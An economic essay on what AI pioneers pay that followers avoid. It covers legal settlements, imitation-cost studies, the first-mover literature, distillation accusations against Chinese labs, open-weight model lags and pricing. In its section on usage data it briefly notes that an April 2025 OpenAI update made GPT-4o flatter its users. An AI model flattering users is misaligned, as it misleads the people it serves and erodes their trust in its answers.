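A pioneer pays to teach customers how to use a new kind of product, a cost that followers can largely avoid. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most people had never used a program that could draft a letter or explain a contract on request. People who learned to do this with ChatGPT could type the same request into a competitor's chatbot a few months later. Coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision, took more teaching because companies had to decide what an agent could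 access and who would check its work. A company that has set those rules for one agent can apply most of them to a competitor's.

The cost of teaching customers what chatbots are for is hard to estimate because much of the teaching happened through free use. If a free user learns this from one company's chatbot and then pays a competitor, the first company's spending on inference for that user is partly a pioneer cost, even though serving customers in general is not. Connecting a product to one bank's records, or persuading that bank to sign, is not a pioneer cost either, because a follower has to do the same work for its own clients.

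### Lawsuits, regulators and safety tests

Anthropic's book settlement is the largest legal bill that an AI developer might claim to have paid on behalf of the industry. Authors had sued the company for using their books to train Claude. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that the training was fair use, an exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He also ruled that the exception didn't cover the pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded and kept. Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Rio Times, November 2026). The settlement covers about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each.

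The settlement was more than a third of what Epoch AI thinks Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025, and almost none of that money helped clarify the law. The useful ruling came before the settlement and cost Anthropic only its lawyers' fees. The settlement set no precedent, and it ended the case before an appeals court could confirm or overturn the judge's view of training.

Anthropic's settlement showed competitors that pirating books could cost $3,000 a book. At $30 a copy, a developer could buy 480,000 books for about $14 million, so competitors have a strong reason to buy them. But piracy was already an obvious legal risk, and a careful follower would have bought the books anyway. A follower that had already downloaded pirated copies can't undo it, and authors who sue it can now ask for the same $3,000 a book, so its bill may be higher than if Anthropic had never settled.

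The ruling on training also helped followers, though less than a final answer would have. A second California judge found fair use that month but warned that such copying will often be illegal, and neither decision binds other courts. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used a rival's case summaries to train a legal search tool, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. The combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, November 2026). Followers will probably keep paying lawyers to argue fair use, as the pioneers already have.

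Followers can also learn what regulators require from inquiries into the pioneer, but they still have to comply themselves. Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data in March 2023, and ChatGPT went offline there for about four weeks while the company improved its privacy notices and gave users a way to object to training on their data. Any later entrant could read those terms and meet them before launch, yet the same regulator blocked the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in January 2025.

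The cost of safety testing includes both inventing test methods and using them. The first developer to measure whether a model could help with a cyberattack has to design the test, build it, and fix early versions that give misleading results. Once that developer publishes its method, a follower can skip most of this work. The follower still has to run the test on its own model and fix any problems it finds, and if the model has new abilities, it may need tests that nobody has invented. A developer that keeps its methods secret bears the same cost without saving other developers money.

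### What imitation cost in other industries

The most direct measurement of what followers save is 45 years old. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner compared how much money and time innovators and legal imitators spent on each of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. An imitator already existed for 34 of the products. For the other 14, they relied on the innovating firm's estimates.

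Imitation cost about 65 percent as much as innovation on average and took about 70 percent as long. But for about half of the products, the cost ratio was either below 40 percent or above 90 percent. For about one in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation, often because the innovator had practical know-how that competitors couldn't get from a patent or from the product. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, a later account of the work, defines imitation cost very broadly to include applied research, prototypes, factories and equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing.

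That makes 65 percent a poor guide to how much research a follower can skip. Suppose factories and marketing made up 40 percent of the innovator's costs, and the imitator had to pay all of that again. If the imitator's total was 65 percent of the innovator's, the remaining 25 points went to research and development. The innovator spent 60 points on research and development, so the imitator spent about 42 percent as much.

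Patents gave the innovators limited protection. Competitors imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products in the sample within four years of launch. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 percent, but by about 30 percent for prescription drugs, whose composition competitors could otherwise work out fairly cheaply. Competitors were more likely to enter within four years when imitation was cheap relative to innovation.

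The innovators launched these products anyway. Mansfield put this down partly to barriers such as brand names, but more to the firms' belief that a product would make money even if imitators appeared within a few years. Pioneers often go ahead even when a follower's costs would be at least a third lower. The sample includes only products that reached the market, so it can't show how many others firms abandoned because they expected imitation.

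### Whether pioneers end up worse off

According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?*, older studies of a large business database called PIMS found that pioneers had an average market share of around 30 percent, compared with 19 percent for early followers and 13 percent for late entrants. The database had two serious faults. It left out firms that had failed, and it let companies describe themselves as pioneers, which 52 percent of them did.

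In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) used books and periodicals, many published when each market was new, to find brands that had since vanished. They studied 50 product categories, from chewing gum to video games, and had full results for 36. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in a category, and counted it as a failure if it stopped selling there under its original brand name. They compared pioneers with early leaders, the firms with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

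| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share in 1990 | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market in 1990 | 11% | 53% |

Chux, for example, began selling disposable nappies in 1950, and Pampers, the eventual market leader, arrived in 1961. Early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. If anything, the sample favoured pioneers, because Golder and Tellis deliberately added categories with famous pioneers or long-lasting leaders. They later extended the work to 66 markets and wrote for MarketingProfs that pioneers mostly fail and rarely keep the lead.

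The comparison with early leaders is much less informative than the failure rate, because a firm could only become an early leader by succeeding. A company that decides to wait can't count on becoming an early leader like Pampers, and Golder and Tellis give no failure rate for followers as a whole. They measured market share, not profit or the costs of pioneering, and they acknowledge that some failed pioneers may have earned a good return before failing. They attribute the early leaders' success to the large resources these firms committed to building the market, which suggests that some pioneers lost because they spent too little.

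Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, found that pioneering makers of both consumer and industrial goods kept an advantage in sales, but on average their extra costs more than cancelled its effect on profit. Pioneers were more profitable than later entrants for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Patents, a strong market position and customers who learned little over time all helped pioneers, and together these could keep a pioneer ahead for good.

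Those firms were not necessarily wrong to go first. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a dollar of profit in year 13 is worth only 29 cents at launch, so a dozen good years could easily outweigh many slightly worse ones. The data also come from PIMS, which leaves out failed businesses and relies on firms to identify themselves as pioneers. Boulding and Christen's results therefore describe early entrants that survived, but a firm deciding whether to go first also has to consider the chance that it won't survive.

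In their second study, *Disentangling Pioneering Cost Advantages and Disadvantages* (2008), Boulding and Christen looked for the source of pioneers' extra costs. They split each business's costs into purchasing, production, and selling and administration. Pioneers paid less for their purchases, but the extra they paid for production, selling and administration was larger. To identify causes, Boulding and Christen tested whether costs changed as expected under conditions that should strengthen or weaken each suspected cause.

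*Entry Timing Strategies* (Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013) lists the six causes in that test. Experience, early access to inputs, and early occupation of the best market position should lower a pioneer's costs. Imitation by followers, vintage effects, and demand orientation (roughly, a focus on demand at the expense of costs) should raise them. The evidence supported all six, though the benefit of market position appeared only for consumer goods.

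Of the three causes of pioneers' higher costs, only imitation clearly passes the counterfactual test. Followers would have had newer equipment anyway, and they save nothing when a pioneer neglects its costs. So even a correct finding that pioneers have higher costs is little help in estimating how much of those costs followers avoided.

### Who counts as first, and what being first causes

Lieberman and Montgomery, who did the most to start this research, are also its main critics. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), they object to how Golder and Tellis classified Xerox. Golder and Tellis treated copying machines as one market, in which 3M's Thermofax came first and Xerox followed nine years later. Lieberman and Montgomery regard plain-paper copying as a separate market that Xerox pioneered, which would make Xerox a successful pioneer rather than a successful follower.

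Golder and Tellis had anticipated the problem that if researchers may define markets as narrowly as they like, every leader becomes the pioneer of something and nobody can disprove the claim that pioneers win. Both sides have a point, and AI markets are also hard to define. Joseph Weizenbaum built a chatbot called ELIZA in the 1960s, so depending on the definition, OpenAI either entered the field half a century after the pioneer or was the first company to sell a general-purpose chatbot to a mass audience. The second description seems more useful for studying costs, because OpenAI's customers had learned almost nothing from ELIZA about what ChatGPT could do.

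The other objection is that a firm may go first because it already has better engineers or more money, which would have helped it whenever it entered. In the hard-disk industry, for example, Franco et al. (2009) found that early entry helped only firms with strong technology, as Fosfuri and colleagues report. Comparing pioneers with followers then mixes up the effect of timing with the effect of being a stronger firm. Boulding and Christen (2003) dealt with this by using instrumental variables. This method uses only the variation in timing caused by something that affects when a firm enters but has no other effect on its profit.

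Cirik and Makadok (2023), in *First-Mover Advantages Versus First-Mover Benefits*, separate two comparisons that earlier studies often confused. A first-mover advantage is the pioneer's result compared with a follower's. A first-mover benefit is the pioneer's result compared with what the same firm would have achieved by waiting. Suppose a pioneer earns $5 million and its follower earns $8 million, but the pioneer would have earned only $3 million if it had waited. The pioneer has a $3 million disadvantage relative to its follower, but it was right to go first because it earned $2 million more than it would have by waiting. Paying costs that followers avoid therefore isn't by itself a reason to wait.

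Whether pioneers appear to have an advantage can also depend on how success is measured. Lieberman and Montgomery (2013), in *Conundra and Progress*, note that profit, market share and survival often give conflicting results. A 1997 study by VanderWerf and Mahon, described in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026), found that researchers were far more likely to report a benefit from pioneering if they measured market share. When VanderWerf and Mahon excluded market share and several other questionable choices of method, they found no evidence of an advantage. Lieberman told the magazine that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", but he also thinks nobody has solved the problem of counting the pioneers that disappeared.

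### What carries over to AI

Mansfield's basic finding, that imitation usually costs less than innovation but is seldom close to free, is the one most likely to carry over to frontier AI. The 65 percent figure doesn't carry over, because it averages products as different as drugs and machinery. Even within that sample, it would have been a bad prediction for most individual products.

Timing is the biggest difference. Mansfield's imitators could often study a finished product before spending much. In AI, a follower that wants to release a comparable model within a few months has to start long before it sees the pioneer's. Suppose both developers spend money at an even rate over D months, and the follower releases its model L months after the pioneer. If it learns only from the released product, then:

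k ≥ 1 − L ÷ D

If development takes twelve months and the pioneer leads by three, the follower has already spent three-quarters of its budget when the pioneer's model comes out, so k can't be lower than 0.75. If the follower takes six months to catch up, the limit drops to 0.5, but it has less time to sell its model before that generation is obsolete. k can fall below these limits if information leaks before the release, or if the follower learned what it needed from an earlier generation.

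The second exception is probably large. Models go out of date quickly, but a discovery about how to train them can stay useful for many generations of models, and so can the public's knowledge of what a chatbot is for. A developer that enters the field two years late can skip work that several successive pioneers paid for, even if it can learn very little from the newest model in time to use it.

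The long-run profit results are harder to apply to AI. ChatGPT is four years old, so Boulding and Christen's results imply that OpenAI should still be in the profitable early period, yet it is still losing money. The extra costs they found for pioneers also came from running an established business, whereas AI followers mostly hope to avoid research costs. Their later paper, *Pioneering plus a broad product line strategy* (2009), found that pioneers could offer a broad range without adding to their cost disadvantage if they made it from versions of a standard product, and that this gave them a profit advantage. That result may fit AI better, because developers do something similar when they sell a model family in several sizes.

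In most of this research, rapid technical change hurts pioneers. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of European mobile phone companies in which the pioneers' advantages in both market share and profit disappeared when third-generation networks replaced the second. The leading AI developers change generations every few months, but they keep building the next generation themselves, and the same company can be first with one capability and copy another. OpenAI may pay to discover something that saves Anthropic money, and the reverse may happen a few months later. For either company, the net cost of going first is the costs it bears that others avoid, minus the costs it avoids because others bore them. A study that gives each market a single pioneer can't measure that.

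## How followers learn from the leading models

Leading developers keep most of their weights, training data and failed experiments secret, but competitors still learn from them by seeing what works, reading papers, downloading open models, hiring their staff, studying finished products and training on those products' answers. Some of these channels save followers much more than others.

### Results, papers and people

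The most basic thing a follower can learn is that an approach works. Suppose five approaches look equally promising, only one works, and each costs $100 million to try. A pioneer that tries them one at a time will spend $300 million on average. A follower that knows which one succeeded can spend only $100 million.

OpenAI gave competitors a hint of this kind in September 2024 with o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI hid the reasoning from users and published little about the method, but it showed that accuracy rose with the amount of computing. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons in a similar way, followed in January 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1's lag behind the closed models at 130 days, the same as the time between the two releases. But DeepSeek had published R1's reinforcement-learning algorithm seven months before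 o1-preview came out, so it can't have learned the whole method from OpenAI.

Published papers can spare followers whole programmes of experiments. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models to find the best balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Other developers could learn the answer by reading the paper, although a careful developer would still check it on its own data. The leading American developers now publish much less about how they train their models.

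A follower that starts from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, doesn't have to pay for the computing that produced those weights. It can spend the money on improving the model instead. Most of the strongest models are closed, though, so the follower usually starts with a weaker model than the leaders have.

Researchers who change employers know which experiments failed, which papers rarely report. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several of them had worked on GPT-3. California, where both companies are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, though employees still can't take documents or code with them. The follower may have to pay for this knowledge. If it pays a researcher an extra $20 million and saves $25 million in experiments, most of the saving goes to the researcher.

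Competitors learn less about failures from finished products, but they do learn what to aim for. A follower can find out which tasks a new model handles well, how it divides up a long job and when it uses other software. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with an advance and the others identify, reverse-engineer and reproduce it. The follower still has to pay for the experiments needed to reproduce the advance.

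### How distillation works

Developers distil a strong model, called the teacher, by collecting its answers to hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and training their own model, the student, to give the same answers. The teacher can also write tasks for the student to practise on, or grade the student's attempts to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges.

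The copying itself is very cheap. In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of improving Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 800,000 answers from a version of DeepSeek-R1. They assumed the answers came to about 600 million tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. Generating the answers would take 8.2 × 10^20 operations and training Qwen3-8B on them only 2.9 × 10^19, because the DeepSeek model is 86 times larger. The total is about 622 hours on one H100 chip, or around $1,200 at $2 an hour.

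Wani and colleagues compare this with the 1.26 million chip-hours needed to train Qwen3-8B, and conclude that distillation is over 2,000 times more efficient. That comparison is misleading as a guide to a follower's budget, because the student started out as Qwen3-8B. Somebody had already paid for the 1.26 million hours, and distillation added 0.05 percent to them. The assumed length of 750 tokens per answer also seems low for step-by-step reasoning, but even at ten times that length, distillation would add only half a percent.

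The student model can still improve a lot. Wani and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, scored 10 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition, while a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 50 percent. Distillation can therefore replace much of the work of post-training, but a follower needs a capable pre-trained model to apply it to.

### The accusations of 2026

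On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. It alleged more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 13 million by MiniMax. According to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026), the company told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June.

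A further accusation came in July, when Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

Anthropic's February statement says the company traced accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says other companies had seen the same activity in some cases. Anthropic also says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

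*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He says the accusations are meant to hold back China's technology and that the whole industry uses distillation. He is right that distillation is common, but Anthropic's complaint concerns fake accounts and the use of a competitor's model without permission. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper when the article was published.

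The evidence of the access looks fairly strong, although Anthropic's statement gives totals and descriptions rather than the underlying records. There is much less evidence about which answers a developer trained on or how much its model improved, because account records can only show what it collected. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it argues in the same statement that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China.

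### Whether distillation explains the catch-up

Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Distillation probably didn't account for most of that progress. If each of Alibaba's alleged exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 58 billion. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, over 600 times as many. Copied answers could matter a great deal in post-training, where a small amount of good data can improve a model a lot, but they couldn't have replaced pre-training.

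The exchanges would also have been cheap. Prices in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) imply that Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens. At that price, 58 billion tokens cost about $1.2 million, or $12 million if the exchanges were ten times longer. Even the larger sum is less than a tenth of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. A follower could therefore easily afford such data, and would save money if the data replaced even a modest share of its experiments.

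The number of exchanges a developer allegedly used for distillation is a poor guide to how much it caught up, which is some evidence against distillation being the main cause. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Anthropic named Z.ai in neither its February nor its June accusation, though Z.ai may have distilled Claude unnoticed or used another company's model. DeepSeek, which had by far the fewest alleged exchanges of the developers named, later released V4 Pro, which came within 2.2 months of a closed model, the smallest gap that *How far behind is open-source AI?* found among the 324 open models it tracked.

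The dates also limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out around June 9, and Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 about five weeks later. That was too little time to collect Fable 5's answers and then pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. If the allegation is true, Moonshot probably used the answers at the end of post-training, although it could have used older Claude models earlier.

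The Decoder sees support for the allegation in Kimi K3's results on cyber exploits, where K3 trailed American models by a wide margin. A student model could well be weak in an area where its teacher model refuses to answer. But Moonshot may have trained K3 less on exploits. CAISI also warns that its estimate for K3 rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

There is also direct evidence that followers do original work. DeepSeek published a new way to compress the memory a model uses while it writes an answer, which makes inference cheaper. It couldn't have copied that from Claude's answers, because an answer doesn't reveal the design of the model that wrote it. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's improvement over Kimi K3 to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. That account comes from a launch announcement. A teacher model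 could have written or graded some of the tasks, but Moonshot still had to pay for the computing.

Distillation probably made post-training cheaper and faster for several followers. It doesn't explain how they built the models they applied it to, and nobody outside the companies can say how many months it saved.

### Why copied answers may fail on long tasks

In a long task, a model's earlier actions determine the situation it faces next, so errors accumulate. Suppose a task has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If any uncorrected error ruins the task, the model succeeds only 19 percent of the time (0.95^32). If it corrects four out of five errors, only 1 percent of steps leave an uncorrected error, and it succeeds 72 percent of the time.

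A student model that learns from a strong teacher's answers sees few of the mistakes it will make itself, because the teacher rarely makes them and developers tend to keep the successful attempts when collecting training data. The student may learn what good work looks like without learning how to recover from its own mistakes. The developer can address this by letting the student practise and rewarding success, or by having the teacher correct the student's attempts. Both methods need more computing and a reliable way to check results, so they save less than plain copying.

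In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short cybersecurity tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it did only as well as a model from nearly seven months earlier. In one simulation, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

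That is the pattern to expect if followers find it easier to reproduce good answers than long stretches of competent work. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls from bad planning or from lacking the skill for one particular step. The result also isn't a clean test of distillation, since nobody has shown that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on Claude's answers.

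### What American companies take from Chinese models

Knowledge also moves from China to the United States. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples of companies adopting these models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

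A company that adapts Kimi's weights skips pre-training and pays only for further training and inference. Releasing the weights also helps Moonshot, which stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that other organisations can run the released model on their own computers.

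The closed American laboratories can also read Chinese papers and inspect Chinese weights. They rarely disclose what they have borrowed, so nobody can calculate the balance of borrowing between the two countries. The work that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish probably saves the American laboratories some experiments, while Anthropic and OpenAI reveal fewer of their own methods.

### How far behind the followers are

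Estimates of the lead, L, depend on what counts as a comparable release. Four measurements of GLM-5.2 gave quite different answers.

| What the testers measured | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
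| Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |

Public benchmarks tend to make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can train for tests they know about, and published questions can end up in training data by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Similarly, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly level with leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report but worse on some others, and put it about eight months behind overall.

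A follower can be ahead on one kind of work while it is behind on most others. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. On Raschka's broader index, K3 is still 95 days behind. A company that sells only website design might care more about the coding result, but that result doesn't show that Moonshot had caught up in general.

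Raschka's newest estimate also depends on the end date he uses. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, on November 4, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. He puts the gap at 93 days as of December 3, because he counts from Fable 5.1's release to the present and no better open model had appeared. Customers could already use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service on October 23, 52 days after Fable 5.1's release. The 52-day gap is the most relevant to a pioneer's profits because it measures the time until a comparable product went on sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3.

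Other measures suggest a longer lead. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index in the first months of 2026. In October, its researcher Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, matched the cybersecurity scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap widened again.

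Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis looked at a longer period. They divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and gave each era's main models a combined score on benchmarks from that time. In each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. This is good evidence that followers have become faster at reproducing a particular advance. But three eras give only two comparisons, and the leaders keep improving while followers catch up with the first model. If leaders also release new models twice as fast, a follower can halve its catch-up time and still be just as many generations behind.

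All these figures compare models that outsiders can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Followers have private models too, so the difference in waiting times is what counts:

internal lead = public lead + pioneer's wait before release − follower's wait before release

Suppose a pioneer releases a model three months before a follower releases a comparable one. If the pioneer kept its model internal for four months before release and the follower kept its own for one, the pioneer's internal lead is six months. A pioneer that uses its best models for research benefits from that extra time. Withholding the models also delays followers from studying or distilling them, but the pioneer loses the revenue it would have earned by selling them.

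### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million model

The most famous figure for what a follower spends is $5.576 million, from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said the figure covered only V3's official training and excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people still compared it with American companies' total spending, which helped set off a large fall in technology shares.

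V3's final run cost $5.576 million, about 7 percent as much as GPT-4's, which cost very roughly $80 million at rental prices, based on the estimates by Cottier and colleagues. GPT-4's final run is a better comparison than OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024, which paid for a year of experiments and the final runs of several models. Dividing by that $5 billion would give a k of about 0.001.

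The ratio changes again when whole development programmes are compared. If final runs made up between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of DeepSeek's R&D compute, as at OpenAI and MiniMax, then V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million to develop. Computing for the whole development of GPT-4 cost perhaps $180 million at rental prices, which would put the ratio between 0.14 and 0.32. The estimate of DeepSeek's spending relative to a pioneer's has now risen more than a hundredfold, although the amount DeepSeek paid is the same in every comparison.

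Even the last range doesn't measure k. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and DeepSeek had better chips, which it would have had even if OpenAI hadn't gone first. V3 was also a better model than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek could have spent less if it had only wanted to match GPT-4.

### What is known about k

Nobody has measured k for a current frontier model. Measuring it would require a follower and a pioneer with equally capable models, and figures for everything each had spent to reach that capability.

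Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, come closest to being such a pair, because CAISI rates them as similar overall. In 2025 OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on R&D compute, while Z.ai would have spent about $366 million if it had kept to its first-half rate. Z.ai's spending in the year before GLM-5.2 isn't public, but even if it had tripled to $1.1 billion, it would have been 12 percent of OpenAI's.

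That estimate probably understates k. OpenAI's budget also paid for video models, other products and research towards models better than GPT-5.2. The Z.ai figure leaves out any chips the company owns, and Z.ai's model was weaker on long tasks. If only half of OpenAI's spending contributed to GPT-5.2, the ratio doubles to about 0.24.

The timing of the two releases suggests a higher ratio. If a follower learns only from the finished model, k is at least 1 − L ÷ D, where L is the leader's lead and D is the development time. With twelve months of development, that minimum is 0.5 for a six-month lead and 0.83 for a two-month lead, which is roughly the lead Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Z.ai's true ratio is close to 0.12 or 0.24, most of its saving must have come from sources other than GPT-5.2 itself, most likely earlier generations of models, years of published research and a narrower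 range of products.

k also varies with the kind of work. It is probably very low for post-training on tasks where a follower can copy good answers, and much higher for pre-training, because a follower still has to run that computation unless it starts from someone else's weights. For long tasks, where copying seems to work less well, it may be higher than the benchmark results suggest. A single value of around 0.1 to 0.5 for the whole of development is consistent with this evidence, but the evidence is too weak to rule out values outside that range.

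## What being first earns

If a follower can match a model for between a tenth and half of what the pioneer spent, a developer needs a reason to go first. One reason is that the pioneer has the market to itself until a follower arrives. It may also gain advantages that last beyond that point, such as customers who don't want to switch or contracts for scarce chips.

### Higher prices during the lead

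Let M be the pioneer's monthly profit, before development cost, while it is alone, and let S be each firm's monthly profit once a follower has arrived. A pioneer with a lead of L months earns L × (M − S) more than it would by releasing on the same day as the follower. If M is $300 million, S is $100 million and the lead is three months, the extra profit is $600 million.

Prices can fall a long way when a lead ends. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, cost $60 per million output tokens. Four months after its release, DeepSeek offered comparable reasoning with R1 for $2.19, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Part of the difference came from R1's cheaper design, so not all of it was profit from OpenAI's lead.

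The best models still sell at a premium. In July 2026, running a standard set of tests cost $5,631 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, $2,437 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $712 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. These totals are a better guide to what users pay than token prices, because some models use far more tokens than others to do the same work. But Fable 5 may also cost Anthropic more to run, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the premium is profit.

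Korinek and Vipra (2024) report in *Concentrating Intelligence* that once several developers had models about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 18 months, and many observers thought the leading developers were barely covering the cost of running their models. Economists call the extreme version of this Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until the price covers only the cost of one more unit. S would then be zero, and a developer could recover C, its development cost, only during its lead.

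S doesn't seem to be zero today. Anthropic made roughly $9 billion before research costs in the first half of 2026, while several competitors sold similar models. Some of that money came from short leads, but probably not all of it.

### Chips, customers and data

Developing and serving models takes chips, data centres and electricity, all of which have been scarce. Korinek and Vipra argue that the early leaders secured much of the supply before others could. Anthropic paid high prices for computing at short notice, and Moonshot paused new subscriptions, which suggests that securing supply early is worth a lot.

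Chips go to developers that order early and can pay, whether or not they have the best model. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had the third-ranked model on LMSYS, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers to the same request. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can reach the frontier. An early order for chips can also become a burden if demand falls.

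Customers who change supplier also face losses and extra work. Taboga's examples include losing a history of past conversations, reconnecting a coding agent to a company's systems, and rewriting instructions and tests designed for one model. Figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, give some idea of how much these obstacles matter. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens there, at an average price of $1.86 per million, even though open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90 percent as well.

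Taboga reads the premium as payment for reliability, integration and not having to switch models. It could also be payment for the last 10 percent of performance, which may matter a great deal in difficult work. Closed models from the four leading American developers still fell from 62 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23 percent in July. Their own traffic nearly tripled over those six months, so customers seem to have mostly sent new work to other models rather than moved existing work. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, and customers elsewhere are probably slower to switch.

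A popular product gives its developer usage data, including what people ask for, which answers they correct and when they give up. Training on this data can improve the model and attract more users. Korinek and Vipra think the effect is real but not the main source of better models. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that usage data can even favour the firm that is behind, if each additional piece of data is worth much less than the last. Training on users' preferences can also make a model worse. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

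Distillation reduces the value of private data too, because a competitor can learn from a model's answers without seeing the conversations that improved it. Private data may be more valuable for long tasks. A developer whose agents work inside thousands of companies can see how long jobs go wrong and how people fix them, and a competitor can't easily learn that from successful answers.

### Investors, staff and faster research

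A successful pioneer finds it easier to raise money and hire. Researchers like to work with good colleagues and plenty of computing power, so a new company often has to pay extra to hire people away from the leaders, as Korinek and Vipra point out.

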